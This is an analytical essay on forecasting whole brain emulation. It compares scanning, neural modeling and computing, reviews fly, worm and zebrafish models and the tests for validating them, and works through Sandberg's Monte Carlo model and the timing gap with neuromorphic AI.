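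Some refinements are feasible. Using 300 compartments per neuron instead of five raises the neurons' share to about 26 exaFLOP/s, which is within the peak speed of the first Colossus. Modeling the chemistry inside synapses adds much more computation, because it multiplies the synapses' share, which is already the larger one. If an emulation needed level 6, with 100 concentrations at every synapse and 1,000 operations per update, it would require 1,000 exaFLOP/s, ten times the peak speed of the first Colossus, and 40 petabytes of memory. Both figures would be ten times larger if the true number of synapses were at the high end. A delay of a decade or more is then quite possible if memory bandwidth is the limit. At level 10, which tracks individual molecules, today's computers can't simulate even one neuron for long enough to be useful.

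Scanning also gets harder with finer detail, but probably more slowly than computing does. Each extra round of stains adds about one more pass of the microscope, whereas a simulation with extra molecules at a synapse must also include their reactions with each other, and fast reactions may need shorter time steps. At the levels of detail in the table, scanning is clearly further from ready than computing, because it still needs thousands of machine-years of imaging and a solution to the cutting problem, while the cluster needed for computing already exists. At a level of detail a few steps finer, computing could be ready later than scanning.

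## How to judge whether neural models are good enough

Unlike scanning and computing, neural modeling has no measured rate of progress to forecast from. A team could double the number of neurons in its model every year and get no closer to an emulation if its rules for those neurons were wrong. We have to judge progress by comparing models with living brains, and some of these comparisons are much easier to pass than others.

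### What a scan leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shape of each neuron and the position of each synapse. It gives only indirect evidence of how strong a connection is, which modelers usually estimate from the number or size of its synapses. It gives weaker evidence of a connection's sign, meaning whether it excites the next neuron or inhibits it. Modelers infer the sign from the neurotransmitter that a neuron releases, which software can predict for fly neurons. The images show little or nothing about several other things that a model may need:

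- Ion channels are proteins that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Their types and positions determine how the neuron responds to its inputs.
- Gap junctions connect neurons electrically. Existing wiring maps often miss some of them.
- Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as serotonin, dopamine and many neuropeptides, that change how neurons behave over anything from seconds to hours. The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that they can activate or silence an entire circuit.
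- Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Images show where they are, but nobody knows how much of their activity a model has to include.
- Learning rules determine how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. A scan captures one moment, so it cannot show them.

Stains can reveal some of the missing molecules, but researchers would still have to work out how a given amount of a protein affects the cell's behavior.

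### Turning a scan into a running model

The simplest spiking models use point neurons, most often the leaky integrate-and-fire type, whose voltage leaks back toward a resting level between inputs. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain. Each neuron has a voltage v and an incoming signal g, both in millivolts:

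dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The voltage moves toward its resting value plus the incoming signal, while the signal itself fades. When another neuron fires, g jumps by a fixed amount for every synapse between the two, upward if the connection excites and downward if it inhibits. When v reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and v returns to rest. The model needs these numbers:

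| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses between each pair of neurons | Varies | The scan |
| Sign of each connection | Excitatory or inhibitory | Software's prediction of the neurotransmitter |
| Resting voltage, V_rest | −52 mV | Earlier fly experiments and models |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV | Earlier fly experiments and models |
| Time constant of the membrane, T | 20 ms | Earlier fly experiments and models |
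| Time constant of the signal, τ | 5 ms | Earlier fly experiments and models |
| Delay before a spike takes effect | 1.8 ms | Earlier experiments |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms | Earlier fly experiments and models |
| Jump in g for each synapse | 0.275 mV | Free parameter, which the modelers chose |

The model's behavior depends heavily on the free parameter, which sets how much g jumps with each spike. One spike through one synapse raises g by 0.275 mV, but v rises by only about 0.04 mV before the signal fades. A resting neuron fires only if v rises by 7 mV, so it needs spikes through about 160 synapses at once. If the jump in g were twice as large, about 80 would be enough, and activity would spread much further through the brain. The modelers also gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants, although real neurons differ in both.

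A multi-compartment model divides each neuron into short sections, each with its own voltage. For section k, the standard equation is:

C dV_k/dt = Σ G_c (E_c − V_k) + Σ (V_n − V_k)/R + I_k

Here C is the section's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers the types of ion channel. G_c is how easily current passes through channels of type c, and it often depends on the voltage. E_c is the voltage toward which those channels pull the section. The second sum is the current from neighboring sections n through the resistance R between them. I_k is the current from synapses. Unlike a single-voltage model, this kind of model can represent how an input's effect differs between the tip of a branch and the area near the cell body.

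More detailed neural models have more unknown parameters. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, has 136 multi-compartment neurons and 14 types of ion channel. Even one density per channel type per neuron would require 1,904 values. Zanichelli and colleagues report that BAAIWorm's builders checked single-neuron behavior against electrical recordings for five neurons, and set the other neurons' parameters by grouping them with similar ones. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of the human brain would need 860 trillion.

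Nobody will measure all of these values directly, so modelers adjust many of them until the model's output resembles recordings. But many different settings can fit the same recordings. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic spiking models remain underconstrained even when they include all the available wiring data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model's rules are right. To show that it is good enough, a model also has to do something that nobody fitted it to do.

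### Five tests

The tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What the model must do | How a wrong model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Predict recordings that the modelers held back | By continuing statistical patterns without the right mechanism |
| Intervention | Predict what happens when researchers silence or stimulate chosen cells | By always predicting no effect, if most cells have none |
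| Behavior | Produce the animal's normal range of actions in a simulated body | By leaving the hard part to the body's control software |
| Learning | Change with experience as the animal does | By using a learning rule that works for one task only |
| Individual | Match its own original better than other members of the species | By matching traits the whole species shares |

A species-generic emulation would have to pass every test but the individual one, and an individual emulation would have to pass them all.

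Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum that an emulation must contain, including a complete and accurate connectome, neurons with compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that grow and disappear. They warn that a model could have all of these and still be inaccurate, so their list cannot replace the tests. No existing model scores well on all of the dimensions they rated.

### Predicting activity

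The best data for the activity test come from larval zebrafish, which are transparent and have about 100,000 neurons. For a benchmark called ZAPBench, researchers held a fish's head still in gel, showed it moving patterns and flashes of light, and recorded over 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours. Immer and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict upcoming frames from the raw video of this activity. They trained it on eight kinds of visual task and kept a ninth kind only for testing. On the ninth, the network predicted the next frame better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

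This network contains neither the fish's wiring nor a model of a neuron, so it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense however well it forecast the recordings. The recordings are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fish's fastest neurons. Schons expected the connectome of the same fish to be finished in 2026. The recordings should then become more useful, because modelers could check whether the wiring improves the predictions.

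Results in the worm show how much data this approach requires. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several kinds of network on them. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the kind that improved fastest with more data, each doubling divided the error by 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

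A wiring map can replace much of this data. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They used no recordings of neural activity to set it up. They assumed that neurons of the same type, of which there are 64, share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown parameters. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, then compared its neurons' responses with the results of 26 earlier studies.

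The modelers trained 50 versions of the network, which gave different results, and concentrated on the ten that detected motion best. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The networks also identified the neurons that respond to motion in particular directions. The modelers then removed one ingredient at a time. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the networks still predicted responses to brightness well, but predicted responses to motion poorly. With wiring known only between cell types, not single cells, predictions were poor in general.

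We should be cautious about trained models because a network can perform well with the wrong mechanism. In real flies, a neuron called T4c prefers upward motion. The 50 networks fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors at detecting motion were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the error of the group with the mechanism backward was less than half a percent higher than that of the correct group. Recording from T4c in a living fly would rule out the wrong groups and settle how two of its input neurons behave. A few well-chosen recordings may therefore be more useful than a lot of extra training.

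Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when wiring alone is enough to predict neural activity, using artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. When the original network had 10% of the possible connections, a copy built from its wiring matched its neurons' activity with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. These results are encouraging because brains have sparse connections, but they also mean that a scan showing synaptic strength is much more useful than one that does not.

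Some researchers now make predictions from the wiring alone and leave the recordings for later. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred that six cell types in the same part of the fly's brain help it see shapes. Such predictions are a fair test because nobody could have fitted the model to results that did not exist yet.

### Predicting the effect of silencing and stimulating cells

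The strongest evidence on interventions comes from the integrate-and-fire model of the fly brain. Shiu and colleagues focused on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis in every run. After the modelers shuffled the connection strengths, the same stimulation activated that neuron in 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

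They then compared the model with living flies whose neurons they could switch on with light. Of 106 cell types, the model predicted that 11 would make the proboscis lift, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. This result also depended on how strongly the modelers stimulated each cell type. Raising the rate from 50 to 200 spikes per second added five false alarms.

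Silencing tests went about as well. The model was right about five of the six neurons it marked as necessary for a fly to respond to water, and four of the five it marked as unnecessary. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would discourage feeding but not stop it when the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both points. Overall, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, or 84% if the screen of 106 cell types is excluded.

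The failures are informative because several involve things the scan leaves out. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, and the model missed a neuron that probably works by releasing others from inhibition. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding. When the researchers blocked a neuropeptide-processing gene only in Usnea, feeding suffered just as it did when they silenced Usnea. Usnea therefore probably works through chemicals that do not appear on the wiring map. Timing is another weakness of simple neuron models. According to *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system*, earlier integrate-and-fire models of the fly's sense of smell failed to reproduce its rhythmic firing.

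These tests also cover very little of the brain. Even with the sugar neurons firing 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons became active, or 0.4%. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the fly's wiring, concludes that the brain's activity is best described in terms of small, independent groups of neurons. If so, a model could do well on feeding tests and still be badly wrong about courtship or navigation.

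Results from the worm are less favorable. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also influenced each other through chemicals released outside synapses. Models of the fly may therefore have succeeded with wiring and signs alone because researchers tested them on fast reflexes that depend mostly on synapses.

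### Reproducing behavior

A model brain needs a simulated body before anyone can test its behavior, and the most advanced attempts simulate a worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, connected model neurons to a detailed body and produced basic crawling, but signals ran only from the neurons to the muscles. In BAAIWorm, signals also run from the body back to the neurons. Its virtual worm senses a chemical, moves its 96 muscles, and follows a realistic zigzag path toward the source. Removing its synapses or gap junctions impaired its forward movement, which suggests that the model brain contributes to that movement.

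But the model includes fewer than half of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces only one behavior. Real worms also reverse, search for lost food, sleep, mate, and learn which smells signal danger. The model's builders tuned the synapses until the activity matched recordings, without requiring each synapse to be excitatory or inhibitory as its neurotransmitter implies. The model's zigzagging might therefore have different causes than a real worm's.

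Critics of emulation often ask why researchers have not emulated the worm C. elegans after mapping its wiring in 1986. One reason is that the first map combined parts of five animals, and later work found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms. Most of the worm's neurons also do not fire spikes, so models of other animals' neurons fit them poorly. Another reason is that the worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation includes them. The best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, because the head swings and the body bends too much for software to track every cell. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

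The worm's history is good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence about whether adding thorough recordings would be enough, because nobody has had both. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so lack of effort may explain part of the delay.

A model can also reproduce a behavior while leaving out most of the brain. simZFish reproduces how a larval zebrafish swims against a current to hold its position, and a robot version did this in moving water. Its units represent the average activity of groups of neurons. It is a useful model of a reflex, but it is not an emulation of a fish.

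The same caution applies to any claim that someone has uploaded a fly or put an emulated fly in a virtual body. Engineers have built detailed simulated fly bodies, so connecting a brain model to one is feasible. However, the scan that Shiu and colleagues used covers only the brain. The nerve cord, which contains the circuits for moving the legs and wings, is missing, and many of the neurons leading to it are incomplete. Anyone who attaches their model to a body has to supply that link. If separate software generates the walking and the brain model merely turns it on, then a lifelike walk is evidence about the software. A video cannot settle this, but a few experiments could:

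- Shuffle the connections in the brain model. The behavior should fall apart.
- Silence a neuron that real flies need for grooming. The virtual fly should stop grooming and otherwise carry on.
- Put the virtual fly in a situation that its builders never tuned it for, such as courtship.
- Let it run for a day and check whether it has learned anything.

A connectome of a male fly published in 2025 covers both brain and nerve cord, about 166,000 neurons, and is a much better starting point. In *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (May 2026), the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, still put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away, so it evidently did not count any existing model as one. Schons gives the same range, based on conversations with experts and technological trends. Both figures come from the group behind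 *State of Brain Emulation*, so they are really one estimate.

### Reproducing learning and individuals

Neither fly model changes its synapses with experience while it runs. The zebrafish network only predicts activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no substantial data exist on how synapses change in larval zebrafish.

Simple forms of learning would make good tests. Zebrafish larvae stop reacting to a harmless stimulus after enough repetitions, and this habituation has separate rapid, short-term and long-term forms. The long-term form requires the fish to make new proteins. A correct model should habituate on the same schedule as the fish, and should lose only the long-term form when protein production stops. A model that tracks only spikes and voltages doesn't represent protein production, so it would need at least one more variable for each neuron or synapse.

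Researchers could also use small animals to test whether a model captures individual differences. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left. Researchers could measure a fly's habits, scan its brain, and check whether a model built from the scan turns the same way. So far, the evidence is more about species than individuals. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model of the circuit that holds a fish's eyes steady, using about 3,000 neurons from one larval zebrafish. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. This supports using one animal's wiring to explain what a species has in common.

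To test a model of an individual brain properly, researchers need activity and wiring data from the same animal. The MICrONS project collected both from a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have proofread only a small fraction of the wiring. A model trained on these recordings could pass the activity test by predicting how the mouse's neurons respond to new videos. But the sample is only 0.2% of the brain, so researchers would learn little about behavior or memory even from a perfect score.

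Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because modelers will have to combine data from many people.

### What to do when nobody can record the whole brain

Recording neural activity is much harder in larger brains. The largest recordings in mice follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that covering every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse, 700 times the current rate, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times the current rate. Light does not reach deep into tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. In people, researchers can record single neurons only during medical treatment, and only in tiny regions.

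Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using worms, flies and fish, rather than recordings of whole mammalian brains, to learn how a neuron's structure and proteins predict its behavior. Researchers would collect data on wiring, molecules, neural activity and the effects of interventions together in these animals, then apply what they learn to scans of larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

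Human emulation probably depends on this step, so progress on it is a better measure of neural modeling than the number of neurons in the latest simulation. Researchers could test it by predicting how a fish's neurons behave from its scan alone, then comparing the predictions with recordings made before the scan. Predicting how a mouse's neurons behave with rules learned from fish would be much stronger evidence, but the rules could fail in mice because mammals have cell types that fish lack.

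### Whether a model needs molecular detail

The physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation may need molecular detail. Engineers design computers with scale separation, so their logic can be modeled without tracking molecules, but the brain may not have this separation because nobody designed it. Molecules inside a synapse may do part of the computation, which a model that tracks only neurons and synapses would omit. The neuropeptides in Usnea, the worm's signals outside synapses, and the proteins behind long-term learning in fish support his argument.

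A model may need to represent the effects of molecules but not simulate each one. For example, a single number for the concentration of a neuropeptide near a cell might correct the prediction about Usnea. The fly model's success also shows that some behavior depends very little on such detail. Modelers can find out how much detail is needed by adding one kind at a time to a model of a small animal and stopping when predictions no longer improve.

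This reply is reasonable, but it has only been tested on reflexes that take seconds. Moods, habits and memories last much longer and may depend more on chemistry. Schons concedes that an accurate neuron model might require hundreds of different molecular labels, which would delay scanning too.

### Whether emulation could fail in principle

Mandelbaum takes the argument about chemistry further. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy without changing the connectome, and hormones affect aggression, so copying the connectome does not copy the mind. He thinks this leaves two possibilities. The mind may depend on functions below the level of neurons, in which case emulation would be possible but would need far more information than its supporters assume. Or consciousness may require the brain's particular biology, a position he associates with the philosopher Ned Block. If so, even very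 detailed software could not be conscious.

He adds that an emulation without consciousness might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and many philosophers think that beliefs require desires. Without feelings, emulations might have neither desires nor beliefs. They would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control, which would undermine the safety argument.

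He first argues that a wiring map is not sufficient. Participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop mostly favored models with more detail than that, up to neurotransmitter concentrations, and Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulators among their requirements. So his point about drugs and hormones is a reason to expect neural modeling to take longer, but it does not show that emulation is impossible.

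The part about consciousness is harder to answer, because no test in the table detects it. Mandelbaum himself says that we cannot yet tell whether the biological theory is true, and that there is no conclusive argument against emulation. Two other leading theories define consciousness by what a mental state does, so they would allow software to be conscious.

His worry about motivation has a more direct answer. If a model reproduces every cause of a person's behavior, including hunger, fear and reward, it will act when that person would have acted, whether or not it feels anything. An emulation that sat idle would have failed the behavior test, and its builders would know they had left something out. Whether an emulation could suffer matters for how people should treat it, but does not affect whether its behavior is predictable.

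## How to work out which technology finishes last and how long the gap is

A human emulation needs all three technologies at once, so it becomes possible on the latest of three dates. Let S be the year when scanning is good enough for a human emulation, M the year when neural modeling is, and C the year when computing is. Then:

emulation's date = max(S, M, C)

If scanning is ready in 2060, neural modeling in 2070 and computing in 2035, emulation becomes possible in 2070 and neural modeling is the last technology. Finishing the scanner ten years earlier would not bring emulation any sooner. Nobody knows any of these dates, so a forecaster has to give each one a range and work out how often each technology comes last.

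### Sandberg's model

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times to find how often each outcome occurs. In the model, emulation requires enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a scanner that can capture at least one human brain, and neuroscientists who know how to turn the scan into a running model. The date when computing is ready depends on the first two conditions together.

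| Input | What Sandberg assumed in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around level 5 (electrophysiology), give or take about one level |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Price of computing | S-shaped curves that follow historical data and eventually level off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Any time in the next 30 years, all equally likely |
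| Time from that start to a working scanner | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from that start to working neural models | A wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

He based the ten-year figure for scanning on large engineering projects such as mapping the human genome, but he had no comparable project for neural modeling. He thinks that by the time researchers learn what kind of project neural modeling resembles, it will be too late for the comparison to help forecasters.

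In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Emulation has a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. Sandberg repeated the analysis with an older set of computing data, and again with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| Computing projection | Median date | Computing last | Neural modeling last | Scanning last | Computing never good enough |
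|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Older data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | Never |

The exponential curve gives later dates because it follows the long-run trend and misses a speedup in computing after 2000. The three runs differ only in how they project computing, yet they give different answers about which technology usually comes last. So the 56% for computing mostly reflects what Sandberg assumed about chip prices. His assumptions also explain why modeling comes last more often than scanning, since he started both on the same date and gave modeling three times the spread. He says that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

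Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when emulation first becomes possible. When computing is last, the number is at most one, because the project can only just afford its machine. When scanning or modeling is last, computers may have been getting cheaper for decades by then. The number is usually below 1,000, but it reaches 10¹⁶ in the most extreme tenth of cases, where the brain turns out to be simple to simulate and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg questions how seriously to take those cases.

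### Which inputs have aged

Sandberg's computing inputs are the most outdated. His main data come from a 2006 paper, and he capped the computing budget at $1 billion, whereas companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that a human emulation with five-compartment neurons and synapses that learn would need about 20,000 H100 chips. Renting them would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, which Sandberg's richer projects could afford today. The estimate assumes software that skips idle synapses and deletes many weak ones, and nobody has checked that a brain model still works after such deletions. The memo also calls its calculations rough, and many were made with the help of an AI model. Even so, computing is unlikely to finish last unless emulation needs level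 6 or finer.

Sandberg counted only processing speed because he expected storage to be ready many years earlier. Memory and the connections between chips are now tighter limits than processing speed, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so a new version of his model would need separate dates for them.

Sandberg's start date for research is also out of date. It marks the point when scanning changes from small exploratory samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. This has not happened for human brains. The closest effort is a US program, launched in 2023, that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, according to Schons. If we discard the 40% of Sandberg's start dates that have already passed, the average start moves from 2029 to 2035. Scanning and modeling then both finish six years later on average, while the date for computing doesn't change.

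Suppose we keep his assumptions about scanning and modeling but treat computing as ready from the beginning. If both take ten years on average, modeling comes last in about 70% of scenarios and scanning in about 30%. The split was more lopsided in his main run, at 35% and 8%, because slow computing came last in many scenarios where scanning would otherwise have finished slightly after modeling.

### A worked example

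A reader can do a simpler version of this calculation by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that computing will be ready before 2040, scanning between 2045 and 2075, and modeling between 2040 and 2100. Suppose also that every year in the scanning and modeling ranges is equally likely, and that the two dates are independent.

Computing is never last, so we only have to compare the other two:

- Modeling finishes after 2075 with probability 25/60. It is then certainly last.
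- Modeling finishes before 2045 with probability 5/60. It is then certainly not last.
- Modeling finishes between 2045 and 2075 with probability 30/60. Scanning finishes in the same period, so each is equally likely to be last.

The probability that modeling is last is therefore:

25/60 + ½ × 30/60 = 40/60 = 2/3

The same ranges give a median date of about 2073 for emulation, later than the medians for scanning (2060) and modeling (2070), because a delay in either technology is enough to delay emulation. Asking experts for a median date for each technology and taking the latest would therefore give a date that is too early.

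When modeling is last in this example, it finishes 21 years after scanning on average. When scanning is last, it finishes 12 years after modeling. The safety argument uses a different gap, which depends on when neuromorphic AI becomes possible.

### Why the dates depend on each other

The calculation treated the dates for scanning and modeling as independent, although the same funders pay for both. The probability that modeling finishes last would rise from 67% to 83% if more money brought both dates forward together, so that the earliest scanner always came with the earliest models. It would fall to 61% if the two competed for a fixed budget, so that the earliest scanner always came with the latest models. The range of dates for each technology is the same in all three cases.

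The technologies also affect each other directly, because models determine what a scan has to capture. If technicians could map all of a brain's wiring by 2050, but modelers discovered in 2060 that they also needed the location of a protein nobody had been staining, then scanning would not have been ready in 2050. The memo treats this as a central risk, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody can go back for missing information.

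This can reverse the order. In the worked example, modeling finishes last two times out of three. Suppose that in half of those cases the finished models turn out to need something that scanners cannot yet record. Scanning then finishes last in those cases instead, and its overall probability of finishing last rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

Scans also supply data for models, which makes modeling more likely to finish after scanning. If modelers needed many complete scans of human brains to find the right rules, modeling could not finish before scanning and would always be last. But they will probably rely mostly on animal scans, so modeling would only have to wait for a good mouse scanner, which should exist well before a human one.

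Sandberg made scanning and modeling partly dependent by starting them on the same date, and he suggested adding the feedback between them in a later version. Because of this dependence, nobody can be sure scanning is finished until modeling is nearly finished. Forecasters can avoid some of the confusion by stating which molecules they expect a scan to record, as well as its resolution.

### Why the order does not fix the gap

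Neuromorphic AI also needs some scanning, some neural modeling and some computing, but probably less of each. Let s, m and c be the years when the three technologies become good enough for neuromorphic AI. Applying the rule of the latest date twice gives:

gap = max(S, M, C) − max(s, m, c)

No published source seems to give this formula or estimate the three smaller dates. The formula is still useful because it shows how much is missing from the safety argument when only the order is given.

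Take a case where scanning is last, which is supposed to be safe. Let S be 2070, M 2045 and C 2035, and let m be 2038 and c 2030. All of these dates are illustrative. Everything now depends on s:

| | Neuromorphic AI needs almost a full human scan (s = 2068) | Neuromorphic AI needs only partial maps (s = 2040) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic AI becomes possible | 2068 | 2040 |
| Emulation becomes possible | 2070 | 2070 |
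| Gap | 2 years | 30 years |

Scanning finishes last in both columns. In one, builders of neuromorphic AI have two years before emulation becomes possible, and in the other they have thirty.

The gap is no more predictable in the supposedly dangerous order, where modeling finishes last. Suppose M is 2070, S is 2045, s is 2040, and both computing dates are as before. The gap is 2 years if neuromorphic AI needs nearly complete neural models and m is 2068, but 25 years if half-finished models are enough and m is 2045.

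A long gap requires neuromorphic AI to meet all three of its requirements early, since meeting even one late delays it. People who think emulation research is dangerous therefore have to argue that all three will be met early, while those who think it is safe need to find only one that won't be.

#### What the spillover argument has to assume

The formula also shows that the order of scanning and neural modeling affects the gap only if neuromorphic AI needs one to be further along than the other, or if progress is uneven. Suppose instead that neuromorphic AI needs each technology to be halfway from its 2026 state to what emulation requires, and that progress is steady. If computing is ready early and the other two technologies are ready for emulation in 2056 and 2076, neuromorphic AI becomes possible in 2051, halfway between 2026 and 2076. The gap is then 25 years whether scanning or neural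 modeling finishes last.

Now suppose that neuromorphic AI needs 50% of the progress in modeling but 90% of the progress in scanning:

| Last technology | Scanning good enough for neuromorphic AI | Modeling good enough for neuromorphic AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural modeling | 2053 | 2051 | 23 years |
| Scanning | 2071 | 2041 | 5 years |

This pattern follows from the spillover argument. It appears only because partial models are far more useful to AI builders than partial scans. If partial scans were more useful, finishing scanning last would leave the longer gap.

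There is little direct evidence for that assumption. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asserts that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to emulation would be quite bad, since AI would benefit first. That range implies a very wide gap, but the percentages are an expression of opinion, not measurements, and they cover emulation research as a whole without separating scanning from modeling.

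The dates s, m and c depend on how capable the neuromorphic AI has to be. The convolutional networks of the 1980s borrowed from studies of the visual cortex and needed no connectome, so for weak neuromorphic AI all three dates have already passed. The safety argument concerns systems powerful enough to be dangerous, so a forecaster should choose s, m and c for those systems.

The gap can be negative. Eth thinks neuromorphic AI requires conceptual understanding. If that understanding came only in 2080, m would be 2080, and emulation in 2070 would arrive ten years before neuromorphic AI.

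### Current views of the bottleneck

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. This rules out computing as the present bottleneck but leaves open whether the bottleneck is scanning or neural modeling, because the missing data include both scans and recordings of living neurons.

Their account of the data points more toward modeling finishing last. They expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single neurons in those brains remain limited for the foreseeable future. Schons reports that many experts think automatic proofreading is close, but that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will still be infeasible by then.

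Data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that pace continues, the 700-fold increase needed to record a whole mouse brain would take roughly 40 years, and the 860,000-fold increase for a human brain roughly 85. Physical limits might stop the trend long before then. So unless researchers learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules, modeling is very likely to finish last. If they learn this from flies and fish, modeling could finish much sooner, and the order would be hard to predict.

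According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, it is unclear whether scanning or modeling is the bottleneck. The paper divides modeling by timescale. Scientists have understood for decades how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds and seconds, so that part is probably manageable. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days are much less certain. To learn these rules, researchers would have to follow the same synapses for days in an intact brain, but methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue and give only one image.

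The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and destroying them at chosen moments to measure what has changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. The memo estimates that the equipment for scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion, so modeling would cost less than scanning if a million measurements were enough, but more if 100 million were needed. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Eth warns that neurons in a dish may behave differently from those in a brain, in which case even 100 million measurements might not be enough.

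Unless the way research is done changes greatly, the odds are therefore perhaps two to one that modeling will finish last at levels 4 and 5. The main reason for doubt is that researchers have never seriously tried to infer function from structure in mammals, so their lack of success so far is only weak evidence that the task is hard.

### How advanced AI could change the order

These forecasts mostly assume that people do the research, but many forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, to arrive before human emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and projections from computing trends center on the 2030s. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform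 people at every task. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Even Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s.

AI this capable would speed up some steps far more than others:

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly all of it | Running the software on the images |
| Preserving, cutting, staining and imaging | Planning the work and running robots | Several weeks of chemistry, plus imaging time that depends on the number of microscopes |
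| Finding the rules for neurons | Choosing experiments and improving simulations | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Testing on a mouse | Analyzing the results | Scanning a mouse brain and checking the model's behavior |
| Checking long-term behavior | Finding early signs of trouble | Running the emulation for long enough |

More microscopes can shorten a scan. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 of them, and scanning it in three months about four times as many. But more money cannot make neurons grow faster. Long-term tests are also hard to speed up, because emulations will probably run at most about five times as fast as a person, according to the memo. Even at that speed, watching an emulation for one year of its own life would take about two and a half months.

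Superintelligent AI might also shorten the modeling step by replacing most laboratory experiments with detailed simulations of molecules inside synapses. Such a simulation now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the corresponding experiment. AI could find algorithms that greatly reduce this cost, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

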